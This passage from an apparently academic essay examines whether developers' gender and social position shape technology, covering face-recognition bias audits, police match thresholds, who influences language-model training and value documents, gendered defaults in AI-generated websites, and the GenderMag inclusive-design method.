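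They therefore built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with a high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers called the three palest "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the pictures through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group that the services got wrong.

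| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as how often a given label is wrong, but its figures only fit together if they show how often a given group gets the wrong label.)

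Intersectionality would lead one to look for disadvantage where gender and skin type combine, and it was largest there, among darker women. Microsoft's service was nearly perfect on lighter women but wrong about a fifth of darker women, so comparing only women with men would have suggested that it was poor at recognising women in general. A white woman at the company who tried it on herself and her white women friends would have seen about one mistake in 60 faces. Comparing only skin types would also mislead, because Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men.

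The causes of these gaps are less clear. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the usual explanation of unbalanced training data and poor evaluation, but none of the three companies had said what its training data were. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that the data under-represented. Differences in photography were another possible cause, since nearly all the darker faces came from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter ones from Nordic countries. They checked this on the South African pictures, which were consistent in quality and included both groups. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women. The check is useful, but it included only about 27 lighter women.

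The evidence about benchmarks is much firmer, because the researchers could count the faces. Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and gender, had slightly more women than men, yet only 7.4% of its people were darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, the figure was 4.4%. When a test includes so few darker-skinned women, errors on their faces have little effect on the overall error rate. If IBM's service had the same error rate for each group on a set of faces with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12%.

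### What the companies did next

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, from 34.5% to about 4% for Face++ and from 34.7% to about 17% for IBM. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

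A company can't change the makeup of its engineering staff much in seven months, so these companies could fix much of the problem with largely the same engineers once they had a reason to look for it. This counts against the claim that a product simply reflects the people who made it.

Identity may have mattered more for noticing the problem. Buolamwini, a dark-skinned woman in a field with few others, has often described how face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. She asked a question that the companies apparently had not. One person's story can't show how often this happens, but it is a clear example of a person's position affecting a research question.

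### Who sets the threshold?

The newest audits examine face recognition, which looks for a particular person instead of guessing gender. The police submit a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software searches an archive for similar faces. A threshold sets how similar a face must be to appear in the results. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also returns more of the wrong ones.

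The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested software that British police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). Using photographs of 401 volunteers and an archive of about 180,000 custody pictures, it counted how often a search returned a match for a volunteer who was not in the archive. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 9.9% of searches for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. At 0.9 it never happened, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the archive.

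The buyers knew about this problem. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The proportion of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

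That fall is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's result, in which a strict threshold lost only a small share of correct matches. Either real photographs of suspects are far worse than the volunteers' pictures, or many of the lost leads were wrong. The police may also have used different thresholds from the laboratory's, but the Home Office and the chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use.

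The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that trained officers check every match and that nobody acts on the software's output alone. These checks reduce the danger to people the software wrongly returns, but the police still decided how many errors to tolerate. They did so after learning whom the errors would affect, so a blind spot among programmers is a poor explanation. The buyers also had a newer version available. The software dated from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the maker, Cognitec, had updated it several times since.

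The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. Using the same volunteers and archive, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the new software made no mistakes for any group. Outside that range, accuracy differed between groups, and at a much stricter threshold the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. A perfect score means the test was too easy to reveal any remaining differences, and security camera images are harder to match than pictures of cooperative volunteers.

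Live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, follows a similar pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. The software recognised Black men most often and white men least often, the reverse of what one might expect. At 50 and below, the rate of false alerts differed significantly by gender and ethnicity. Software can therefore be fair at one setting and unfair at another, and the person who chooses the setting may have had no contact with its developers.

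### A white woman on the test card

Race shaped imaging technology long before computers. In *TechnoFeminism*, Wajcman uses Richard Dyer's history of film stock and lighting that suited white faces. Digital cameras have a similar problem. Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. They cite the Canadian communications scholar Lorna Roth, whose 2009 history covers the reference cards that photographic laboratories used to balance colours. For decades, Kodak's cards showed a white woman.

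Gender alone does not explain what was wrong with that standard, because it was based on a woman's face. If Kodak had employed more white women, they would have had little reason to complain about pictures of themselves. According to Roth, the company improved its film's rendering of browns after makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about how their products looked. Customers with money to spend got a change that Black families with badly exposed photographs had not.

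Safiya Noble centres her argument in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) on commercial pressure. Around 2010, a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography among the first results. Noble argues that people tend to treat a search engine as a neutral library catalogue, when it is an advertising business whose rankings favour what gets money, links and clicks. Google later changed the results for that phrase, so it did not have to accept the earlier ranking, even if that ranking reflected what was on the web and what people searched for. Noble also wants people who design such systems to study the history of race and gender, a demand that concerns their knowledge more than their identity.

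The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *Race After Technology* (2019), uses the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing fairer than the human decisions it replaces. The phrase alludes to the old Jim Crow segregation laws of the American South. She argues that programmers can build such technology without being racist, simply by being indifferent or by habitually treating past records as neutral.

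In 2019, Ruha Benjamin wrote in *Science* about software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had found that it predicted future medical costs and treated them as a measure of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The cost records may have been accurate, and the fault was in using costs to represent illness. Costs are easy to obtain and matter to insurers, so the market explains that choice better than anyone's dislike of Black patients does.

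Bias can also run against men. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) examines AI models that answer questions about pictures. Most of them were more likely than average to attribute negative personality traits to men (for over 60% of the traits) and to Middle Eastern people (for at least 88%). They also tended to give negative traits to darker-skinned people and positive ones to women. A company that checked these models only for prejudice against women would have found few problems.

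### Software with only two answers

The services tested in *Gender Shades* could return only "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru call this view of gender reductionist and note that the companies never said whether they were classifying identity or biological sex. The researchers used the same two labels because the systems and the older benchmarks did, and assigned them based on parliamentarians' names, titles and appearance.

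In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes, one of the two philosophers who revisited Adam's work, had mainly criticized the decision about categories. Nearly all the research Keyes read on automatic gender recognition treated gender as having two values, and most of it treated gender as fixed and visible in the body. If gender instead depends on how a person identifies, a photograph can't settle it, and the people the software gets wrong will often be transgender. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a supporting test by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people correctly because they had no correct category to choose.

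More data would not solve that, because a program trained on photographs that all carry one of two labels will still give one of two answers. Keyes's conclusion is therefore more radical than that of Buolamwini and Gebru, who wanted companies to close the gaps in accuracy. In Keyes's view, it would be wrong for software to assign a binary label to people who had not been asked, even if it were equally accurate for everyone with such a label.

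The argument is convincing where a label affects an individual, for example if software decides who may enter a women's changing room. The case is less clear for statistics. Researchers who study mixed programming teams guess gender from names, and without those guesses nobody would know how few women work on those projects. Buolamwini and Gebru also needed gender labels to find that darker-skinned women were getting worse service. Keyes could answer that researchers should ask people their gender where they can, and that a rough count doesn't require a face scanner.

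The companies chose the two gender categories and sold gender classification bundled with other face-analysis tools. But passports, forms and most research used the same two categories, so almost any team of the period would have done the same. A transgender engineer might have objected at once, though there is no record of such an objection at these firms, or of how managers would have responded. Shared convention explains the choice better than the particular outlook of the engineers.

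Outside pressure has since changed some products. Google dropped gender labels from its image-labelling service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face service. Amazon and Clarifai still offered it when *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested their services, which were about seven and four percentage points less accurate, respectively, for people with Down syndrome than for others. When the researchers counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence, the gaps grew to 24 and 15 points, whereas a stricter setting had reduced unfairness in the police software.

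### Are the data to blame?

Many engineers would say that the data cause these failures, rather than the makers. Cowgill's experiment supports this view, since programs written by women and men were about equally biased when they worked from the same sample.

The usual reply is that choosing the data and the benchmark is a design decision. *Gender Shades* supports this reply, because a small research team built a balanced benchmark from pictures on public websites, and three large companies could easily have done the same. Dataset makers still face this choice. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) checked widely used collections of faces against a ten-point scale of skin tones and found that none had a significant share of faces from the darker half, including two collections designed for testing fairness. The study used software to estimate skin tone, which adds some error, but hardly enough to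 hide a large group.

The choice of how to measure skin tone may affect whether an audit finds bias. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) compared two measures on a large set of face images used to train emotion-recognition software, in which only about 2% of the faces were dark-skinned. They concluded that the more common measure may overlook differences in accuracy that affect darker-skinned people. An auditor using that measure could therefore miss a problem and honestly report that there was none.

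Keyes and Creel add that better data can't fix a bad choice of task. Technology companies responded to criticism of face recognition by collecting more varied faces, which brought more people into a surveillance system that some of them would rather have avoided. A Black woman may reasonably want police software to stop confusing her with strangers and also want the police not to search for her face at all.

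But the reply that somebody chose the data is weak because it applies to every dataset, even one chosen only because everybody else used it. If any bias in the data counts as proof of the makers' outlook, no finding could count against the claim. Any result, good or bad, could be attributed to the makers' outlook, and if a very different team produced the same result, its members could be said to have absorbed the outlook of their profession. The same difficulty arose when researchers called the women who designed the Digital City masculine.

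The claim becomes testable again if a critic names an alternative that the makers could have chosen at the time, at a reasonable cost, and gives a reason to expect that people in a different social position would have chosen it. *Gender Shades* meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody has compared the benchmarks that differently composed teams choose when they are free to choose. If teams with several dark-skinned women used the same standard collections as everybody else, habit and convenience would explain the choice better than identity. The police threshold already fails the second condition, since the chiefs tried the fairer setting for a month and gave it up because it produced fewer leads.

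## Whose judgement shapes a language model?

The police chiefs who gave up their fairer threshold had only one number to change. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such number for its opinions. It learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next, and people influence the result at five stages:

1. Engineers choose the text and write filters that discard some of it. The learning at this stage is called pre-training.
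2. Company staff write instructions that define a good answer.
3. Annotators follow the instructions. They write sample answers and rate the model's own, and engineers adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. This adjustment is called post-training.
4. Company staff write general principles for the model's behaviour. Some companies have a model apply these and rate answers in place of annotators.
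5. Before release, staff and outside testers choose the test questions and decide what score is good enough.

### Who does the work

Choosing the training text, the first stage, can build an outlook into a model without anyone expressing one. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) partly on web pages that a filter had picked because they resembled a reference collection, which included pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The engineers used the votes as a free, automatic sign of quality. In 2016 about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men, according to the Pew Research Center. It's unclear how far the filter changed the balance between men's and women's writing, and companies now disclose much less about their training text.

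In 2022, OpenAI gave an unusually full account of its annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It had hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, half were men and 44% were women. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

Annotators' pay depends heavily on the country and the task. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Advertised salaries for annotators in the United States are many times higher. Companies rarely publish such details, so there is no reliable picture of the whole workforce.

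On this evidence, annotators are a more mixed group than the engineers but have less authority. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and settled difficult cases when annotators asked. The home economists who tested microwave ovens were in much the same position.

### Does it matter who rates the answers?

The most direct test is Ali, Zhao and colleagues' *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. All the prompts concerned gender and the model had no safety filter, which gave women and men much to disagree about. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did, though these percentages seem to describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the difference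 in scores. Gender made no significant difference to ratings of emotional awareness, but Black participants' ratings were 44% higher than white participants'.

The researchers then trained copies of seven small models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, so the raters' gender had a modest effect on the models.

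Technical decisions, which engineers make, had larger effects. Keeping every rating, including the disagreements, reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority's view, and a five-point scale reduced it 22% more than a yes-or-no question. Women's ratings were also far from a single point of view. Women agreed with one another no more than men did, and both groups scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

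Studies of people who label offensive posts mostly find that demographics explain little of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) covers tweets that people labelled as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation. Women were slightly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ethnicity and region did matter, and annotators from Africa were much less likely to call a tweet sexist.

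*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from three datasets. No single characteristic, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same post. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

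Wang and colleagues split each judgement, *y*, into three parts:

*y* = *c* + *d* + *e*

Here *c* is how a broad public would see the post, *d* is the shift typical of people with the rater's characteristics, and *e* is whatever is particular to the individual. If *e* has variance *σ*² and is unrelated from one rater to the next, averaging *n* raters reduces that variance to *σ*²/*n*. With 100 raters it falls to a hundredth of *σ*², but averaging does not reduce a shift that all the raters share. This explains why information about the raters barely improved a model's predictions of one person's label but did improve its predictions of averages.

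A small difference between groups can still decide a label. Suppose 52% of women and 47% of men find a post offensive. Gender explains about 0.25% of the variation in their judgements. But if a company uses the majority's judgement, a very large panel of women will label the post offensive and a very large panel of men will not. Real panels are often much smaller, so chance matters more. A panel of five women would label the post offensive about 54% of the time, and a panel of five men about 44%.

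Some reported effects of gender may also come from how researchers analyse ratings. In one of the datasets that Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed for *Who and What?*, 262 people gave about 13,000 ratings, roughly 50 each. If a few of the women are severe judges, a simple analysis treats each of their ratings as separate evidence that women are severe. Earlier researchers had found effects of gender and age in this dataset, but once Maurer and colleagues allowed for each person's general severity, no personal characteristic had a clear effect on its own.

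The remaining differences depended on both the person and the text. In the first dataset, older people reacted more strongly than younger people to hateful words. In another, women seemed to judge posts containing slurs about prostitution more harshly. Ratings also varied with how much people valued protecting others from harm, and this held in both halves of a sample of more than 4,000 annotators.

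*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), however, reports that rich combinations of characteristics explain a substantial part of the variation even though single ones explain little, as intersectionality would predict. Maurer and colleagues found that age and politics combine in this way in ratings of hate speech. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

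A company can't learn a group's views just by telling a model to imitate the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested AI judges told to answer as a member of a particular group. On politeness, only five of 11 profiles shifted the judge's answers in the direction that the group actually differed from the average.

### Whose opinions come out?

If developers' outlook strongly shaped their models, Chinese and American models should have different values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country. One covered moral values such as loyalty and fairness, and the other asked whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

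All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the second questionnaire, the Americans' lead, measured on a similarity scale from −1 to 1, was roughly 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, reduced the lead only slightly. The Chinese models' results are striking because the Chinese government requires companies to build socialist values into their models. Many of the models tested are now old. Five refused some of the questions on justifiable actions, so the researchers left those five out of that comparison.

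Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found even less difference between countries. He gave a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models formed one cluster to the left of parliament's average, and the maker's country did not predict a model's position within it. The main models from each company agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%).

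The lean to the left may depend on the type of question, though. When Barmettler gave leading models the official booklets for 48 referendums, their answers were closest to the positions of centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its answers on the referendums.

Other evidence suggests that a model's judgements reflect those of its makers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. They chose this method over questionnaires because people seldom ask a chatbot for its views on a numbered scale. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were critical of people who had criticised China.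 American models answering in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did.

Models from companies in the same country also differed. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned towards conservative nationalism. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up because so many people use the models.

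These findings can be reconciled. A company or government that cares about Hong Kong can train a model on that subject. It has less reason to work on what the model says about divorce, where the answer probably comes from text that all the companies use. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of how models translate recipes when the request mentions a conflict, credits Bladon and Bent with showing that much of models' geopolitical bias comes from post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven companies' models before and after that stage, and in six cases the answers shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region.

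Barmettler also attributes the leftward lean largely to post-training, citing a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that post-training moves models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people. Judging by OpenAI's early annotators, annotators in the Philippines and Bangladesh are an unlikely source of those opinions, though many were highly educated. The instructions company staff wrote for them are a more likely source. Nobody has separated the effects of the annotators and the instructions by giving the same annotators instructions written by different people.

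### Who writes the principles?

OpenAI calls its principles the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Some rules are fixed, but most are defaults that users and the developers who build on the models can change. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

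In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. Someone who had nursed a parent through lung cancer might have preferred a different default, and so might a tobacco farmer. OpenAI acknowledges that such decisions are "inherently value-laden" and that greater intelligence would not settle them.

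OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Models should also follow relevant social norms, which raises Wajcman's question about whose experience standards treat as normal. Norms about how frankly to discuss contraception, for example, differ between countries and between generations in one family.

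The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The company tests models against the Spec with a set of sample scenarios, which can catch a model that breaks a rule but can't show whether the rule itself is a poor one.

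Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote significant parts. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments and collected responses from earlier Claude models. In training, Claude judges possible answers against principles of this kind, which reduces the need for human raters. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values.

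In this case, a woman wrote most of a document that influences the answers millions of people receive. Her training in philosophy may have influenced the text more than her gender did, which would be evidence against the view that makers' gender determines a design. Neither company has published the gender, class or nationality of everyone who contributed, and the two differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their models to show how much the makers' gender matters.

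Both have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. About half the ideas in the resulting list matched Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

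Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback on an earlier version of the Spec. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave. Most of their views matched the Spec, and the company changed some passages where they did not. In both companies' exercises, the public could make suggestions and vote, but staff decided which suggestions to adopt.

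### When a model designs the website

A model that writes software also makes many of the design decisions. In the July 2026 experiment *Biased or Personalized?*, ChatGPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 built 800 websites for invented people, including personal sites and online shops. The models' design decisions varied with the age in the request and the gender that the name suggested.

The basic layout was the same for everyone, but the colours differed. Among 120 personal websites that the researchers examined by hand, pink and purple appeared only on women's sites, and 29 of DeepSeek's 35 dark-blue sites were for men. The models also invented skills for the site's owner. DeepSeek listed woodworking for all 15 older men and knitting or crochet for all 15 older women, and neither skill for anyone else. It listed web development for 14 of 15 young men and three of 15 young women. ChatGPT listed programming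 more evenly, for seven young men and six young women.

Some differences were in the code, where users are unlikely to look. The online shops DeepSeek generated averaged 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women, and the women's shops had more code in each file. It is unclear whether these differences made the women's shops worse. ChatGPT's shops showed no significant difference in code by gender.

The stereotypes come partly from the task. When a request for a website about somebody's hobbies doesn't list any, the model has to invent some or leave blanks. Every request also included a name, so we can't tell whether men or women got the treatment that an unnamed person would have received. Neither model is among the newest.

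The researchers then watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed that the content fitted what ChatGPT had stored about them, but nobody mentioned the design or the code. Half had first spent seven minutes sketching ideas on paper, and six of those ten made sites with several pages. Seven of the other ten kept the layout that ChatGPT first gave them. Sixteen of the 20 chose their own colours, so people can override the model's choices when they have a preference.

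This reverses the I-methodology, because a coding assistant contains a representation of the designer as a user. If a 66-year-old programmer called Susan accepts the first version, her age and gender have influenced the product through what other people have written about women like her, but her own knowledge and tastes have not influenced it.

"The developer's social position" can therefore refer at once to the positions of Susan, the staff who decided how far a model should adapt to its user, and the people whose writing the model learned from. Hiring more women as programmers would add the outlook of people like Susan only where those programmers know what they want and insist on it.

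### Does any one person's outlook survive?

One argument is that no individual's outlook can matter much in a system that learns from the writing of millions. The best evidence is the Chinese models with American values, since even a government with a clear policy hardly changed their answers. The weak link between annotators' characteristics and their labels also supports this argument. An engineer who disliked working mothers would find it hard to give a model that view without deliberately training it in.

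However, a few people decide what to do with all this material. They choose the filters, write the instructions and decide whether to count the views of a minority of raters, and their decisions apply to everyone who uses the product. The contrast between Gemini and Grok and the shifts during post-training would be hard to explain by training text alone.

Each argument seems right about a different stage. Differences between individual annotators mostly average out, but decisions about instructions and principles do not, because each model has only one set. The evidence that makers' positions affect these decisions, however, concerns companies and countries. No study has tested whether women and men at an AI company would write different instructions. Ali and colleagues' method would make such a test affordable. Groups with different proportions of women and men could each write instructions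 for the same annotators, and researchers could train a copy of a small model on each resulting set of annotations.

Similarity between models also makes their mistakes harder to avoid. In the 1960s, a woman rejected because of her score on IBM's aptitude test could apply to the many firms that did not use it. But if Barmettler is right that the leading models agree with one another more than members of a political party do, a user who dislikes one model's assumptions will often find the same ones in another.

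## What changes a design: hiring, working methods or law?

Users can't escape an assumption that all the leading products share, so change has to come from the people who make, buy or regulate those products. A software manager once took a problem like this to Margaret Burnett, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. According to *Squashing inclusivity bugs in open source software*, medical practitioners used his application to program patients' devices. Most of the customers were women, many of them disliked the application, and all of his developers were men. He could have hired women, changed how the men worked, or waited for a law requiring one or the other. Burnett gave him a method for the second option.

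### Hiring a more varied team

Hiring is supposed to change a design by adding somebody who notices what the others miss. Not all policies for bringing women into computing depend on this, as Zorn, Maass and colleagues (2007) explain in *Gender Designs IT*. Some are meant to remove unfair barriers, and would be justified even if every product stayed the same. Others assume that women have different skills or understand women customers better, and only these give a reason to expect a different design.

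The evidence that hiring more women changes designs is mixed. Women patent and sell somewhat different things from men when they can choose their own projects. But Zorn and her co-authors cite research by Knut Sørensen and by Els Rommes in which having more women designers did not necessarily lead to products that suited women better.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one woman in five and one man in fifty would notice a particular flaw, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one person on a team of ten notices it is about 18% if all ten are men, 46% if two are women and 70% if five are. If the company instead shows the design to ten women from outside, the chance is 89%. In this example, testing is more likely than hiring to reveal the flaw, but testers usually see a product after the company has decided what it is for, and a colleague can object earlier.

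Critics of hiring as a remedy point out that the two women on that team may end up speaking for all women on top of their own work, while their colleagues feel excused from asking users. This is a good reason to hire more than two, because several women will disagree with one another, making it harder to treat any of them as the women's representative.

A related objection is that sharing an identity with users doesn't make a developer an expert on their lives. A well-paid engineer may know very little about how a cleaner applies for benefits on an old phone, even if both are women. Rommes, Bath and Maass (2012) recall in *Methods for Intervention* that working-class women and women of African descent made this criticism of feminism itself, which had white middle-class women in mind. Supporters of hiring can reply that experience helps developers see which questions to ask, even if it doesn't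 answer them. Joy Buolamwini's experience with face-detection software raised a question that she needed a carefully built benchmark to answer.

The hardest objection to answer about relying on hiring is that a diverse team still works towards its employer's goals. Startups with products for women were at a disadvantage with a mostly male launch audience even when women had founded them. One reply is that companies should hire women into the jobs that set the goals. This fits the finding that customers differ more with the founder's sex than with the inventor's. It also implies that hiring more women into junior jobs, though much easier, is unlikely to change designs.

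Hiring more women would not have solved the problem that Johanna Sefyrin identified in a computer project at a Swedish government agency. Her study, which Rommes, Bath and Maass describe, concluded that women were already contributing to the design but that nobody counted their work as design.

### Walking through a design as Abby and Tim

Burnett's method is called GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier. A team examines its software through the eyes of invented users who differ in five ways:

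- Motivation: they use technology to get a task done, or because they enjoy it.
- Information: they gather everything relevant before acting, or follow the first promising lead.
- Confidence with computers, compared with their peers.
- Risk: they avoid unfamiliar features, or try them readily.
- Learning: they prefer step-by-step instructions, or like to tinker.

Abby (in later versions Abi, for Abigail or Abishek) has the traits that are more common among women. She is cautious, thorough and less confident, and wants to finish her task. Tim (Timothy or Timara) is at the opposite end of each scale, and a third persona, Pat, has a mixture. The method is based on the assumption that a design that works for both Abby and Tim will also work for people in between.

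Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, used it on Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers. Two analysts who had never tried the method went through these steps:

1. They chose a persona and a task, such as finding papers on a subject from the top-ranked institution, and split the task into smaller goals.
2. At each goal they asked whether Abby would think of it, whether she would know what to do, and whether she would know afterwards that she had done it right.
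3. Whenever the answer was no or maybe, they wrote down which of her traits caused the difficulty.
4. They repeated the walk-through as Tim, and the team then redesigned the page around the traits they had noted.

Users picked an institution by ticking a box in a list that also showed how many publications each institution had. The analysts thought Abby would mistake the list for a chart. They also expected that after ticking a box she would see no sign that it had worked and would blame herself. They thought Tim would probably click on something more prominent first. The team removed the numbers, cut the list from ten institutions to five and displayed the chosen filters above the results.

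Twenty academics and graduate students then tried a set of tasks on paper prototypes, ten with each version. The researchers counted a failure whenever somebody was stuck for a minute or asked for help. There were 13 failures with the old version and six with the new one. Women failed twice as often as men with the old version. The gap disappeared with the new version, and men did better too.

The numbers are very small, and a single change, a pointer showing how a list of authors was sorted, accounted for four of the seven avoided failures. The analysts had expected that change to help mainly people like Tim, but it also helped people with each of Abby's traits. In another task, copying a citation, four people out of ten failed with each version because an icon was easy to miss and the analysts had overlooked it. The method seems better at finding problems than at predicting who will have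 them.

### Does it work outside the laboratory?

The largest test comes from Critique, Google's code-review program. Its Suggest Edit feature lets a reviewer rewrite a line instead of describing the change in a comment, but it was hidden behind a small pencil icon in only one of the two places where people read code. Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024), in *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*, report that workshops totalling about three and a half hours produced 30 findings, of which the team fixed ten. The main changes were a labelled button in both places, an entry in the user guide, and the words "Save suggestion" in place of "Save", which a cautious reviewer might have thought would alter a colleague's code.

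The researchers compared about 21,000 people who started using Critique before the redesign with about 32,000 who started after it. In the old version, a woman who had not yet found the feature was 18% less likely than a comparable man to discover it at any given point. In the new version, women and men were both about 2.4 times as likely to discover it as men had been before. The original gap was modest in practice, since an estimated 65% of men and 62% of women would have found the old button by their thousandth comment.

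The study didn't assign people to versions at random, and the two groups joined the company at different times, so something else may have contributed to the result. It also didn't compare the method with an ordinary usability check, and anyone asked to look carefully might have moved a hidden button. Murphy-Hill and his co-authors reply that GitHub hides a similar feature behind a cryptic symbol, so the problem can't be that obvious. Their reply reasonably suggests that designers easily miss such things, but it doesn't show that they needed Abby to find this one.

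A redesign for Abby can also make something worse. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that explains how an AI player chooses its moves in an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The developers had used GenderMag to add exact winning chances and a list of the AI's top five moves. The study had 69 participants without AI training. Those who used the new version scored higher on understanding the player, averaging 129 against 109 for the old version. The gap between women's and men's median scores was 24 points with the new version, compared with 44 with the old.

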